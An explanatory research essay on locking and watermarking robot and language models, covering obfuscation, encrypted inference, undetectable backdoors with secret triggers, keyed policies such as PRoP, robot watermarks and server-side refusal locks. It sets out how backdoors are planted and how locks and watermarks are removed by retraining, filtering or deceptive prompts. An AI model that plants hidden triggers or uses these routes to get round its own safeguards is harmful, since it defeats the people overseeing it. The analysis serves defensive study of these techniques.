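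The same team proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. If two programs of the same size compute the same function, nobody should be able to tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. iO doesn't guarantee that any particular secret stays hidden, but Goldwasser and Rothblum showed that an efficient obfuscator of this kind is as good as any other, according to the history in *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026). *From Worst-Case Hardness of NP to Quantum Cryptography via Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2025) traces the later work, from a first candidate by Garg and colleagues to a 2021 construction by Jain, Lin and Sahai that relies on long-studied assumptions. Most cryptographers would now probably bet that iO is possible.

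In one early line of obfuscation constructions, a program with s logic gates grew to a size of about s^10.92, which researchers later reduced to s^5. Even if each of π0's 3.3 billion weights needed only one gate, which is far too few, s^5 would be about 4 × 10^47. These formulas leave out constant factors, but no plausible constant would make a program of that size practical.

Newer designs grow far more slowly, in some cases almost in proportion to the size of the circuit and of a proof about it. Even so, *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) describes iO as "far from practical". It attributes much of the overhead of recent schemes to an encryption routine that runs again for every bit of input. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 1.2 million bits, and the kitchen arm needs two images for each chunk of movement. The paper's design replaces the repeated encryption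 with simpler matrix products but relies on less established assumptions.

Working obfuscation software is still limited to small programs. *Implementing BP-Obfuscation Using Graph-Induced Encoding* (2017) describes an obfuscator that dropped part of an earlier design to be feasible and handled only programs that read each input bit once. PSE's *Machina iO*, the roadmap of a project to make iO practical, puts the project's progress at 10%. Researchers can already obfuscate a program that only compares an input with a stored password, and do it in seconds. Obfuscating the password check doesn't protect a robot model, because an attacker can skip the check and take the model.

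### Three days for half a second of movement

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and the result is also encrypted. Cheng and colleagues describe how to use it to lock a model. The maker encrypts the weights and publishes them. The user encrypts the inputs and runs the model, but only the maker can decrypt the output, and does so only for authorised inputs. The user never sees the unencrypted weights. Breaking the encryption would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers have studied for years and believe to be hard.

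Christie and colleagues report from their own tests that inference under this kind of encryption can be up to 10^7 times slower. Applied to the kitchen arm's 27 ms, that gives:

0.027 s × 10^7 = 270,000 s = 75 hours, or about three days.

The arm would compute for three days and then move for half a second. The team doesn't describe the network or hardware it tested, and "up to" implies a worst case, so the true figure for π0 could be very different. Cheng and colleagues put the slowdown at 10^3 to 10^5 on current workloads, which would mean 27 seconds to 45 minutes per chunk. Cheng's slides on the same proposal, *OML*, give about 1,000 for the best software. The arm can tolerate a slowdown of about eighteen, so even a slowdown of 1,000 is more than fifty times too great.

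Even with faster software, the maker would have to decrypt every chunk, so the arm would stop whenever it lost its connection, just as it would with a hosted model. The maker could instead run the model on its own server in 27 ms. The encrypted version does improve privacy by keeping the camera images in the kitchen. But the maker would also need proof that each number it decrypts is an action, because a dishonest customer could send back an encrypted weight.

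### Hidden triggers

Model locks resemble backdoors, which are hidden mechanisms that change a model's behaviour when an input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines what a dishonest company could do if hired to train a model. In its example, a bank buys a program that decides on loans. The company keeps a secret key, and anyone who has the key can get an application approved by making tiny changes to it, perhaps to the last digits of the amount. In a model lock, the maker would plant the backdoor and the licensed kitchen would hold the key.

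Their most general construction works on any classifier. The altered model treats part of each input as a message with a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer named in the message, and otherwise it behaves as the original would. Without the signing key, nobody can efficiently find an input on which the two models differ, even by reading the code. Seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

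This would work well for the maker of the kitchen arm if the cook can only send requests. Against someone who has the weights, it has the same weakness as the licence check, because anyone who finds the signature test may be able to skip it. A lock also has to hide much more than the loan program's trigger, which gives a yes or no that the key holder has written into the message. Cutting an onion takes hundreds of joint positions per chunk, and these depend on what the cameras see, so the cutting skill itself has to be somewhere in the file.

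Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that nobody can efficiently detect, even if they can see every weight. They proved this for simple networks with one hidden layer, whose weights the training algorithm draws at random and never changes. In one version, each hidden unit computes cos(2π(g · x + b)) from the input x, with random g and b. The dishonest trainer chooses each g so that g · k, its product with a secret key k, is almost exactly a whole number plus a half. Adding k to the input then shifts the angle in every cosine by half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign and flips the final decision. Telling these weights from honest ones would be as hard as solving certain lattice problems that much of the newest encryption relies on.

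This version would make a poor lock, because anyone with a single triggered input and the original can subtract one from the other to recover the key, k. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) removes this weakness in theory by showing that an obfuscated network can contain a backdoor that is undetectable in the weights and impossible to copy from examples. The proof assumes that iO exists, so building the network would involve the overhead described above.

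Whether a trigger survives further training depends on the construction. Goldwasser and colleagues found that most natural versions of the signature backdoor survive gradient descent, the standard training method. They also proved that anyone can convert a neural network into one of similar size that gradient descent does not change. The new network takes a majority vote among three copies of the old one. A small change to any single weight affects at most one copy, so the output stays the same, the gradient is zero, and gradient descent leaves the weights as they are. They left open whether the backdoors that nobody can detect in the weights also survive training.

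If a maker used the majority vote as a lock against retraining, it would stop someone who only knows how to run a standard training script. But a person who can read the weights could train one of the three copies alone, and the proof doesn't cover that case. The vote is also designed for yes-or-no outputs, whereas a robot policy produces continuous ones.

A more basic difference is that a backdoor has to survive training by a customer who doesn't know it is there and wants something else from the model, while someone attacking a lock knows about it and trains for exactly the behaviour it blocks. Being undetectable is of little use to a maker who sells the arm with a licence for cutting, because the licence reveals that cutting is locked.

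### OML as a way round the limit

Cheng and colleagues propose OML (open-access, monetizable and loyal), a type of model that anyone could download and run but that would work properly only with the owner's permission. Several of them belong to the Sentient Foundation, and the work began as a white paper for the start-up Sentient, so they have a commercial interest in the idea. *Training AI to be Loyal* (Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, calls the combination a "seeming impossibility".

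An OML user sends the owner h(x), a short code computed from the input x, and receives a permission that is valid only for that input. The model's output must be within a small distance ε_utility of the original model's output if the user has the permission, and further from it than a larger distance ε_robust if not. The lock may add only limited computing time. An attacker who has the whole file and N authorised answers must not be able to build a standalone copy or forge a permission for a new input.

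For the kitchen arm, every new set of camera images is a new input, so the arm would need two permissions a second. If h(x) conceals the images, the owner can't tell whether the arm is about to slice an onion or threaten a cook, and can only decide whether to trust the account. The definition also requires only that unauthorised movements differ from the correct ones, so an arm that swung its knife at random would satisfy it.

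The team proves three results about what is possible. No scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers. If iO exists for the kind of model in question, an OML scheme exists too. The remaining theorem treats each authorised answer as a training example. An attacker can learn a copy with average squared error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, from about

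N = C · (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

answers to random inputs, where d measures how complex the family of models is and C is a constant. Owners must therefore issue fewer answers than this.

An attacker may be able to copy the model while staying below the limit. The formula gives a number of answers that is enough for an attacker who starts with no trained model, and one who starts with an open robot model may need far fewer. A licensed arm working eight hours a day would record 20 hours of data in two and a half days, and 20 hours is the upper end of what Physical Intelligence needed to fine-tune π0 for various tasks. If those recordings work as well for training as the company's own data did, a limit low enough to prevent copying would also prevent the kitchen from using the arm.

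Cheng and colleagues compare several ways to build such a model, including secure processors, homomorphic encryption and ordinary software obfuscation. Obfuscation mixes the check into the network's calculations. In their example, a common operation, max(x, 0), becomes max(x, 1) when the check fails. This adds almost no computation, but they offer no proof of security and expect a dedicated attacker to get past it.

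The owner could also withhold a small but critical part of the model. With π0, this might be the action expert, which is less than a tenth of the network. An attacker would then have to train a replacement, which could take much less work than training the whole model. The amount of work would depend largely on how many training examples the replacement needs. The arm would again depend on a connection to whoever runs the withheld part.

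OML 1.0, the version the team built, can detect unreported use of a language model but doesn't block anyone from using it. It trains secret questions and answers, called fingerprints, into the model. Companies that host the model sign a licence, put down a deposit and promise to report every use. Inspectors send the secret questions to public services, and a company loses its deposit if it gives the secret answer but hasn't reported the query. If a company hides a share α of its queries, inspectors using n independent fingerprints catch it with probability 1 − (1 − α)^n. With a tenth of queries hidden and 50 fingerprints, that is 99.5%.

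Such odds could well deter a business that resells a model online. But an inspector can't send questions to a robot arm in a private kitchen, and Cheng lists undetected private use among the weaknesses of OML 1.0. Cheng also concedes in the slides that enforcement after the fact may increase safety risks and that the owner can't withdraw access once a host has the model. For dangerous uses, Cheng argues that permission must be required before the model runs, because "harm cannot be monetized". OML 1.0 doesn't require this, so it mainly helps owners detect unauthorised use afterwards rather than prevent it.

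### Why a longer key hardly helps

Makers can easily lengthen a key. Christie and colleagues used 32-bit keys in their study with human participants and 128-bit keys in simulations. There are 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, possible 32-bit keys, and about 3.4 × 10^38 possible 128-bit keys. Their paper gives an example in which evaluating one key takes a nanosecond, but an attacker who had to run π0 once per guess would need 27 ms for each.

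| Key length | Time to try every key at 1 ns each | Time to try every key at 27 ms each |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 4.3 seconds | 3.7 years |
| 128 bits | 1.1 × 10^22 years | 2.9 × 10^29 years |

On average, the search would find the key halfway through. A thousand graphics cards would cut the 3.7 years to less than a day and a half, so a 32-bit key is weak even at the slower speed. No amount of hardware makes a search of 2^128 random keys practical. Passwords that people choose are much easier to guess than random keys of the same length, because attackers can try the likely ones first.

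Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker can restore the cutting skill by retraining in a week, including the time to record demonstrations. Trying every 25-bit key at 27 ms per guess takes ten days, and trying every 50-bit key at a nanosecond per guess takes thirteen. Beyond those lengths, an attacker who compared the two routes would choose retraining, so the maker would gain nothing by going from 50 bits to 128.

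Longer keys don't make retraining harder. In a keyed network, the layers that produce movement receive only numbers that another part of the network computes from the key. Further training can change how those layers respond to these numbers, whatever the length of the key.

### The cheapest route

An attacker doesn't have to defeat the strongest part of a lock. The cost of getting the forbidden behaviour, C, therefore has an upper limit:

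C ≤ min(C_key, C_extract, C_retrain, C_substitute)

C_key is the cost of finding, stealing or borrowing a valid key. C_extract is the cost of extracting a working model from the locked one, whether by reading decrypted weights, removing a check or training another model on its authorised outputs. C_retrain is the cost of training the missing skill back into the locked network, and C_substitute is the cost of getting the same behaviour from a model that has no lock. These costs include the attacker's time and expertise, so they vary from person to person. A robotics student may find retraining easy, while someone with no robotics background may have to rely on a file that someone else has unlocked.

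The maker can raise some of these costs. A long random key makes guessing infeasible but does not prevent theft, and a secure processor can make extraction harder. Supplying the cutting skill in a separate encrypted file can raise C_retrain. But once one person publishes an unlocked copy, everyone else's C_extract falls to the cost of a download.

The maker can't control C_substitute. If people can teach an open model such as π0 a skill with a few hours of demonstrations, even a perfect lock on a newer model would add no more than those hours and the use of a graphics card to an attacker's work. A lock can add more work than that only for dangerous skills that people can't easily teach an open model.

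## Experiments with keys in robot policies

The closest thing to a direct test of a model lock on a robot is PRoP (private robot policies), a privacy method that Christie and colleagues at Virginia Tech published in 2025. They start with a robot that has learned how one person likes their dinner. Anyone who runs the robot can work out that person's tastes by watching it cook. The team wanted the robot to cook that way only for someone with the person's key, and to hide the behaviour from everyone else, including people who hold the trained model.

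A maker could turn the same design into a lock by having the key unlock cutting instead of the personal recipe. With a wrong key or none, the kitchen arm would behave like a model that had never learned to cut.

### How the key changes the network

A trained policy has a fixed set of inputs, so a maker can't add a password to them without rebuilding and retraining part of the network. PRoP leaves the inputs alone and applies the key further inside. A small extra network, the key encoder, turns the key into a list of numbers δ, one for each feature in a hidden layer. (Features are the numbers that one layer passes to the next.) The layer then computes

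z_(i+1) = f(W_i · diag(δ_i) · z_i + b_i)

Here z_i is the incoming features, W_i and b_i are the layer's own weights, and f is its usual nonlinear function. The term diag(δ_i) multiplies each feature by its own number from the list. The encoder's last step keeps these numbers between −1 and 1, so a key can weaken a feature or reverse its sign. If the features are (2, 3) and the key produces (0.5, −1), the layer receives (1, −3). Without a key, the robot skips the multiplication, so the features pass through unchanged.

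A person who deletes PRoP's encoder is left with only the default behaviour, unlike someone who deletes a licence check. The lock should also add almost no time to the kitchen arm's 27 ms of inference, because the list δ depends only on the key and the arm could compute it once at start-up.

The drawback is that the personal behaviour is still in the file, so every unlicensed kitchen would receive weights that contain the cutting skill. Christie and colleagues write that the personal policy is "mathematically inaccessible" without the key, but they give no proof, and their evidence comes from trying wrong keys. An attacker with access to the weights doesn't need that exact key, because any other list δ that produced the same behaviour would also work.

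### Training on wrong keys

The network has to learn which keys to accept. For one user with the key k′, the training process minimises

L(θ, φ) = L_personal(k′) + Σ_(k ≠ k′) L_default(k)

where θ stands for the policy's weights and φ for the encoder's. L_personal measures how far the robot's actions are from the personal behaviour when it has the right key. L_default measures how far they are from the original policy's actions when it has some other key k, and a missing key counts as one of these. With several users, the formula has one personal term for each.

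Nobody can compute that sum in practice. PRoP estimates that a single pass over all eight-character passwords would take more than 500 years, even at a billionth of a second per password. It therefore trains on samples: some random keys, the missing key, and near misses that differ from a real key by only a few bits. Neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so without the near misses an almost correct password might produce almost the right recipe. An attacker could then tell when a guess was close to a real key.

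PRoP learns the boundary between right and wrong keys from examples, so it may accept some wrong keys that were never tried. An ordinary password check avoids this problem by comparing the two strings exactly. Suppose one wrong key in a million unlocked cutting. A test of a hundred random keys would almost certainly find none of them, but an attacker who needed 27 ms per guess would find one in about seven and a half hours.

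Withdrawing a key is also awkward. The maker would have to retrain the network so that the old key produced the default behaviour, then install the new weights on the arm. An owner who kept the old weights could still use the old key.

### Results in simulation

Christie and colleagues compared PRoP with two alternatives of about the same size. One was an ordinary network that takes the key as an extra input. The other was a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), a network that compresses its input into a short code before producing an output. All keys in the movement tasks were 128 bits long.

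In the first task, a simulated robot learned from demonstrations to move to a goal. With the right key, it instead moved to a point at a fixed offset from the goal. These networks had about 50,000 parameters. In the second task, a simulated arm learned a similar reaching task by trial and error, using networks with about 100,000 parameters. The third task used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. With the right key, the network added a fixed number to each digit, so it might label a 3 as a 5.

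The team ran 100 simulated experiments, testing the right key, random keys and keys with one wrong bit. It reports that PRoP did significantly better than the alternatives in every environment and with every type of key, but also that PRoP did about as well as the ordinary network in the simplest movement task. These two claims seem to conflict. PRoP's advantage grew in tasks with more dimensions. The most useful result for a lock is that keys with one wrong bit revealed far less of the personal behaviour with PRoP than with the alternatives.

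All these networks learned the default and personal behaviour together, from scratch. The maker of an existing robot model would have to add a key to a network that already works. PRoP's design allows for this, but the main simulations don't test it.

Another experiment on the digits gave up to 512 users each a different key and a different relabelling. The paper's text gives the limit only as "X users", apparently an unfilled placeholder, but according to a caption, performance held steady up to about 16 users and then declined. The alternatives declined much faster. Sixteen users sounds too few for a company with thousands of customers. A cutting licence would be easier because all the licensed kitchens would unlock the same skill, but the team didn't test many keys for one behaviour.

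### Twelve people and a sandwich

The team also tried PRoP on a UR-10, an industrial robot arm, in a mock kitchen. Twelve people from the university each chose a username and password and ordered a sandwich from a list of ingredients. The researchers then converted each password to a 32-bit key and used it to train PRoP and both alternatives on that person's order. Each policy assembled sandwiches with the participant's key, a random key and a key that differed from the participant's by one bit.

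A personalisation score counted how often the sandwich matched the key, up to a maximum of three. PRoP had the best average, but its lead wasn't statistically significant against every alternative. A second measure counted leaks, such as a wrong key producing the participant's sandwich. PRoP had the fewest, significantly fewer than the CVAE. The team doesn't claim a significant difference in leaks between PRoP and the ordinary network that took the key as an extra input.

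With 12 participants, only large differences would have reached significance, so PRoP may well be better than the ordinary network even though the study doesn't show it. The measure of leaks is also a little odd, because it went up when the right key produced the wrong sandwich, which is a fault but reveals nothing. The study does show that a key can switch the behaviour of a real arm, in this case the order in which it stacked ingredients.

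### Noise instead of a default

In an appendix to the version on their laboratory's website, Christie and colleagues describe a variant that works more like a conventional lock. It is meant for a company whose weights leak by accident. The network learns to act normally with the right key and to output uniform random noise with any other key. This makes the whole policy useless without the right key, whereas standard PRoP still does everything the original model did.

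The team tested this on a goal-reaching task and on the handwritten digits, in what it calls "a few simple simulations". It plots digit accuracy against the number of wrong bits and concludes that people without the key can't use the policy, but it gives no numerical results in the text.

This variant could keep a rival from using a stolen model, but it is much less suitable for a kitchen, where random joint commands could make an arm without the key swing its knife. A maker could presumably train the network to output "stay still" instead of noise, since the method only needs some target output for the wrong keys, though the appendix reports no test of this.

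Neither version quite does what the maker of the kitchen arm needs. Standard PRoP adds a behaviour that the original policy lacks, so it suits a cutting skill the model hasn't yet learned. If the model can already cut, the maker first has to train cutting out of the model's default behaviour, and the skill may be easy to restore. The noise variant locks behaviour the model already has, but it also locks stirring and washing up.

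### What nobody has tested

Christie and colleagues did not test PRoP on a large VLA. π0, which has 3.3 billion parameters, is about 33,000 times the size of their larger movement network. They say the method is easy to apply to pretrained models, and mention VLAs as a case where adding a password input would be hard. Their only evidence from a transformer, the type of network behind most language models and VLAs, is a small text generator that switched from Shakespeare's style to Mark Twain's. The generator was evidently far less capable than a modern language model, since its sample text includes "A munifical smanch one of him".

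The team also didn't try to lock a dangerous skill. A sandwich made in the wrong order harms nobody, and a lock that fails one time in a hundred would still hide a sandwich preference quite well, but the same failure rate could be far too high for a lock on cutting.

The most important omission for an open model is that these experiments test only wrong and missing keys, not attacks on the weights. An attacker might try to train the network further until it cuts without a key, and researchers have tried such attacks on other kinds of locked model. The omission is easier to understand given PRoP's privacy aim, because a stranger who doesn't know what someone eats has no examples to train on. Examples of cutting are easier to get, since anyone can demonstrate how to slice an onion.

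A limited search found no later key-based lock on a VLA, only recent ones for other models. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) gives a language model separate keys for general, coding and mathematical use, and assumes that the attacker doesn't control a secret on the server. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) locks image and text classifiers. Without the key, their accuracy falls to the level of guessing.

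### Reading a key from a robot's movements

Other researchers have used keys to watermark robot policies, which identifies a model but doesn't stop anyone from using it. Two of the three methods described here have been tested on full-size VLAs.

Amir, Flageat and Prorok (2025), in *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking*, set out to recognise a policy without any access to the robot. Their method, CoNoCo, relies on the slight randomness that many learned policies have. At each moment the policy picks an action

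a = μ(o) + σ(o) · w

where μ is the preferred action for the observation o, σ sets how far the robot may stray from it, and w is random noise. CoNoCo replaces w with noise that it generates from a secret seed and filters to a secret band of frequencies. Taken one at a time, the actions have the same distribution as before. Over many actions, the robot has a faint tremor in the secret band.

An inspector who has the key regenerates the noise and compares it with the robot's recorded speed. The comparison uses coherency, which works like a correlation at a single frequency and ranges from 0 to 1. Its advantage is that a robot's inertia and friction, which reshape every command on its way to becoming movement, leave it unchanged as long as they act in a steady, linear way. The inspector's software also tries a range of possible timings, because the camera and the robot run on different clocks.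 Under idealised conditions,

coherency² = R / (R + 1)

where R is the power of the tremor at that frequency divided by the power of everything else in the recording. If the two are equal, the squared coherency is 0.5. If the tremor is nine times as strong, it is 0.9.

In the real-world test, a small wheeled robot drove to random points while a motion-capture system tracked it. The test included 40 runs with the watermark and 40 without, each 50 seconds long. CoNoCo's detection was among the best of the four methods compared, and the robot did its task about as well as without the watermark. Detection from video was almost perfect in tests that used rendered images of simulated robots, including a pendulum and a running two-legged machine. A simpler watermark made of several sine waves was just as easy to detect, but an inspector with the wrong key could detect it too, so it couldn't show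 who owned the policy.

In most tasks the inspector needed about 1,000 actions to detect the mark reliably. The cameras were fixed and always had a full view of the robot. Amir and colleagues accept that people or objects in the way would make detection harder, and both are common in a working kitchen. They also trained each policy for a single task. The method works only with policies that add random noise to their actions.

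The team tried to remove the watermark by adding noise to the robot's actions. On the pendulum, a modest amount ruined both detection and the robot's performance. On the running robot, the inspector could still identify the watermark after the noise had swamped the original actions. An attacker who discovered the secret frequency band could filter it out, but would also remove any useful movement at those frequencies. In the team's made-up example, where 60% of the policy's signal fell within the band, strong filtering distorted the intended behaviour by 37.5%.

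That example favours the watermark, because the owner has a reason to choose a frequency band that the robot's task hardly uses. In a later study, a filter removed most of a sine-wave mark from the actions of π0.5 and changed the movement only slightly. The rate of detection from a single run fell from 82% to 17%. The researchers used the sine wave as a stand-in for marks like CoNoCo's and didn't attack CoNoCo itself.

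### A mark in the starting noise

The filter test comes from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models*, who wanted a mark with no band to filter. Liu and colleagues put the key into the random noise that models such as π0 refine into each chunk of movement. On selected chunks, the model starts from

z′ = √(1 − β²) · z + β · r

where z is ordinary noise and r is noise that a generator produces from the key, the number of the run and the position of the chunk. The weighting keeps the distribution of z′ the same as that of ordinary noise. In the main experiments β was 1, so the keyed noise replaced the ordinary noise entirely on those chunks, of which each run had at most five.

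To detect the key, the owner takes the robot's commands and searches for the starting noise that would have made its own copy of the model produce them, then measures how well that noise matches r. This is difficult with π0.5 on a single arm, because the model outputs 32 numbers at each step and the arm uses only seven. The owner repeats the comparison with 32 decoy keys to see what score a wrong key would get, and adds up the evidence from several runs. The strength of the evidence grows with the square root of the number of runs, so 16 runs give evidence four times as strong as one run.

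The team tested π0.5 and LingBot-VA, a world-action model that first predicts how the scene will change and then works out the action. Both controlled simulated robots, with one arm in one set of tasks and two arms in the other. With 16 runs, the owner recognised the marked model every time in all four combinations of model and task set. The threshold was meant to keep the rate of false accusations at 1%, but the rate was 2.4% in one combination, LingBot-VA with two arms.

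Task success changed by between −4 and +7 percentage points, with no consistent loss. The owner could also give each customer a different key and identify whose copy was running. From a single run of π0.5, the right key ranked first among 33 candidates in 44% of cases with one arm and 23% with two arms. With 16 runs, it always ranked first. This could help the maker of the kitchen arm show which restaurant had passed its robot on.

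Liu and colleagues assume that the weights and the noise generator stay hidden, either on a server or inside a sealed package. In the terms used for the kitchen arm, the attacker has query access or device access with the seal intact. The method does not work against someone who downloads π0.5, because they can start it from ordinary noise and the mark never appears.

An attacker can sometimes hide the mark without access to the model's internals. Applying strong smoothing or random jitter to π0.5's commands on the single arm cut the detection rate to below 20%, even with 64 runs, and the arm still completed its tasks about as often as before. The same treatment had no effect on LingBot-VA's mark.

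### A message hidden in training images

*Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents GuardVLA, the only one of these watermarks for models that people can download. Before release, the owner hides a short secret message in the camera images used for training, making changes too slight to notice. Fine-tuning on those images leaves a trace of the message in the weights. For π0.5, the team warped the images slightly instead of hiding a message.

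To check a suspect model for the watermark, the owner replaces the component that passes image features to the language model with a "trigger projector", and the component that produces actions with a classifier. The classifier outputs the probability that the model carries the watermark. The robot doesn't move during the check, and the watermark has no part in normal operation.

The owner trains the two replacement parts on three versions of the model: one with the right message, one with random messages and one with none. These parts act as the key and are much larger than PRoP's 128-bit key. In one test they had 427 million parameters. The hidden message was only six bits long, which allows 64 different messages.

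Sun and colleagues used simulated tasks to test OpenVLA-OFT (a version of OpenVLA with improved fine-tuning), a smaller model called VLA-Adapter, and π0.5. The classifier gave marked models a probability of at least 99.7% and the other versions at most 0.6%. Task success rates mostly rose or fell by a few percentage points. The largest drop for a marked model was from 99.6% to 96.8%.

An early design of the test, which used the classifier without the trigger projector, gave a 98% probability that the mark was present in an official model that had never carried it. Adding the projector fixed this error for that model. It would be sensible to try the method on many more independently trained models before using it to accuse a company.

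The team also built a version that shows the mark in the robot's movements. With a different pair of replacement parts, a marked model moved the arm along a distinctive path, while unmarked models with the same parts did not. This may be the closest example yet of a keyed behaviour in a full-size VLA. It isn't a lock, because the model does all its normal work without the key, and much of the unusual movement could be encoded in the replacement parts rather than in the model.

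Checking a suspect's model requires access to the connections between its parts. A company under investigation might provide that access, or a court might order it to. Private misuse would probably go undetected, as with OML 1.0's fingerprints.

### What survives retraining

The three watermarks differ most in how changes to the model affect them. Distillation, in the last column, means training a new "student" model to imitate the original.

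| Watermark | After fine-tuning | After compression | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir and colleagues | No test | No test | Discussed, no test |
| Liu and colleagues | Detected every time with 16 runs | Detected 56% to 100% of the time with 16 runs | No better than chance |
| Sun and colleagues | Probability close to 100% | Probability of 100% | Probability of 100% |

CoNoCo has no fine-tuning result because the owner adds its noise while the policy runs, outside the trained network. Anyone who controls that software can put ordinary noise back. Liu and colleagues also add their noise at run time. Their fine-tuning results cover variants that the owner makes and releases with the keyed noise still in place, so they show that honest updates don't destroy the mark but give little evidence about what a thief with the weights could do.

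In one experiment by the same team, the attacker did have the weights, but not control of the starting noise, and fine-tuned the model to defeat the detector. In most cases the mark remained or the robot stopped working properly. The attacker's best result was with LingBot-VA on two arms, where the owner's success rate at naming the right key fell from 99.9% to 57% and task success fell from 82% to 66%. The owner could still tell that the model was marked.

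GuardVLA's mark is in the weights, so its results are more relevant to open models. In one test, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a marked model on a different set of tasks until it succeeded about 99% of the time. In another, they removed one of the model's two camera views and trained it to use only the other. The classifier's confidence stayed near 100% throughout both tests. It also stayed there when they fine-tuned the model to hide the difference that the trigger projector relies on, although task success fell from 96.8% to 86.6%.

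The two distillation results may differ because the students learned from different material. In Liu and colleagues' test, the student learned from the original model's actions, which contain no repeated pattern that it could copy. Sun and colleagues' student also learned to match the original model's internal features, and it may have acquired the mark that way. A student that learned only from actions might have lost GuardVLA's mark too.

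GuardVLA is some evidence that some of what a maker trains into a VLA can survive ordinary fine-tuning. A lock might not last as well, because an attacker would fine-tune the model on the skill the lock blocks. Sun and colleagues' argument for why GuardVLA's mark persists assumes that the fine-tuning is moderate and not aimed at the detector.

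## Experiments with locked language and vision models

Researchers have studied model locks mostly in language models and image classifiers. Some of their experiments include the attack missing from the robot studies, in which someone who has the weights trains the network until it works without a key. They designed most of these locks to protect a company's income, not to prevent harm.

### Locks on a company's server

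*Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) describes a lock for a chatbot company that wants to sell skills separately, such as mathematics or writing database queries. Customers can only send requests, and the company already knows who they are, so Locket needs no password. For each skill, the company trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes the model refuse requests for that skill. When a customer logs in, the server attaches the adapters for every skill the customer hasn't paid for. A maker that hosted the kitchen arm's model could similarly attach a "no cutting" adapter for unlicensed kitchens.

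People can often use prompts to get around a language model's refusals. To counter this, Locket's training searches for the small disturbance δ to the model's internal features, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, that would do most to make the model answer a forbidden request. It then trains the adapter to refuse despite the disturbance. The training also penalises changes in the answers to unrelated questions.

Attaching several adapters at once caused a different problem, because their effects added up until the model answered everything with "Sorry, sorry". Locket therefore caps the combined change ΔW in each layer:

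ΔW ← ΔW · min(1, c / ‖ΔW‖), where c = τ · max_i ‖ΔW_i‖

Here ΔW_i is the change made by adapter i, and ‖ΔW‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. The constant τ is at most 1, so the combination is never stronger than the strongest single adapter. In the team's example, τ = 0.8 worked best.

DeepSeek-7B-Math, a seven-billion-parameter language model, originally solved 40% of the mathematics problems in the test. It solved none when mathematics was locked, and 45% when mathematics was available but three other skills were locked. Locking mathematics lowered its general knowledge score from 53% to 51%. The team also ran automated attacks that write deceptive prompts. The most successful attack got past Locket's mathematics lock 5% of the time, compared with 95% for a password lock that the team also trained.

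A 5% success rate for attackers might be acceptable to a company selling subscriptions, but it is high if the aim is to prevent harm. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and the company might notice them and close the account. The measure also counts any answer without words such as "sorry" as a success, so some successes may have been useless answers.

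Skills that overlap are harder to separate. The general-knowledge test includes some mathematics, and locking general knowledge lowered the mathematics score of another model, Llama-3-8B, from 28% to 22%. Robot skills probably overlap at least as much. An arm trained to refuse cutting might also become worse at spreading butter with a knife.

Locket offers no protection once someone obtains the underlying weights, because these are unlocked and the server adds the lock. He and colleagues limit their claims to customers who can only query the model, and cite earlier work in which fine-tuning reactivated locked skills.

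K-OTG, the method with separate keys for general, coding and mathematical use, also depends on a server. In *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)*, each training example appears twice. One copy begins with a key and ends with the proper answer, while the other has no key and ends with a marker that means "blocked". The software also scrambles the model's last hidden features, just before the layer that chooses the next word. The scrambling matrix is

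T = P · S · H₁ · H₂ · H₃

where P shuffles the features, S reverses some of their signs and each H is a reflection. The software computes a new T for every request from a secret on the server. These operations preserve lengths and angles, so a user with the right key loses nothing when the server reverses them.

A locked version of Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters solved 67% of school mathematics problems with the key and none without it. The original model had solved 94%, so the locked version appears to have lost some ability, but the test had only about 20 problems. A key for the wrong role produced useful output for at most 10% of prompts. The lock also cut the model's speed by about 40%, from 23.3 to 13.7 tokens a second. If π0 slowed down by the same factor, its 27 ms would become 46 ms. That would be fast enough when the arm needs a new chunk of actions every half second, but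 not when it has to respond to every camera frame. Faster code would probably reduce the delay.

In normal service, K-OTG doesn't run the model for a request without a key. The server returns the "blocked" marker, much as a licence check would. The scrambling is useful only if someone gets past that check, and K-OTG assumes that nobody can remove the scrambling step or read the server's secret. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can do both unless special hardware prevents it.

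### Withholding a twentieth of the network

AdaLoc is designed for a model whose weights leak. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* gives the attacker the whole locked file, knowledge of the network's design and up to a fifth of the training data. The missing part is the key, which consists of some of the model's own weights:

κ = {(i, θ_i) : i ∈ S}

The key in AdaLoc is a list of positions i and the values θ_i that belong there. AdaLoc ranks the neurons in each layer by the total size of their weights, stores the weights of the top 5% in the key, and sets those weights to zero in the model file. A licensed machine writes the values back before it runs the model.

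AdaLoc's main advantage is that the company can keep improving the model. Each update trains only the weights in the key, so customers need a new key but not a new model file. Fine-tuning a model for a new task undid three earlier locks. With the earlier locks, an image classifier called ResNet-152 scored between 80% and 93% without the key after such an update on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten categories. With AdaLoc, it scored 10% without the key, the same as guessing, and 91% with it. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the AdaLoc scores were 1% and 89%.

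Restricting the updates in this way reduced accuracy only slightly on images but by up to about eight percentage points on text. The company also can't withdraw an old version with this method, because a customer who keeps the old key can still combine it with the same file.

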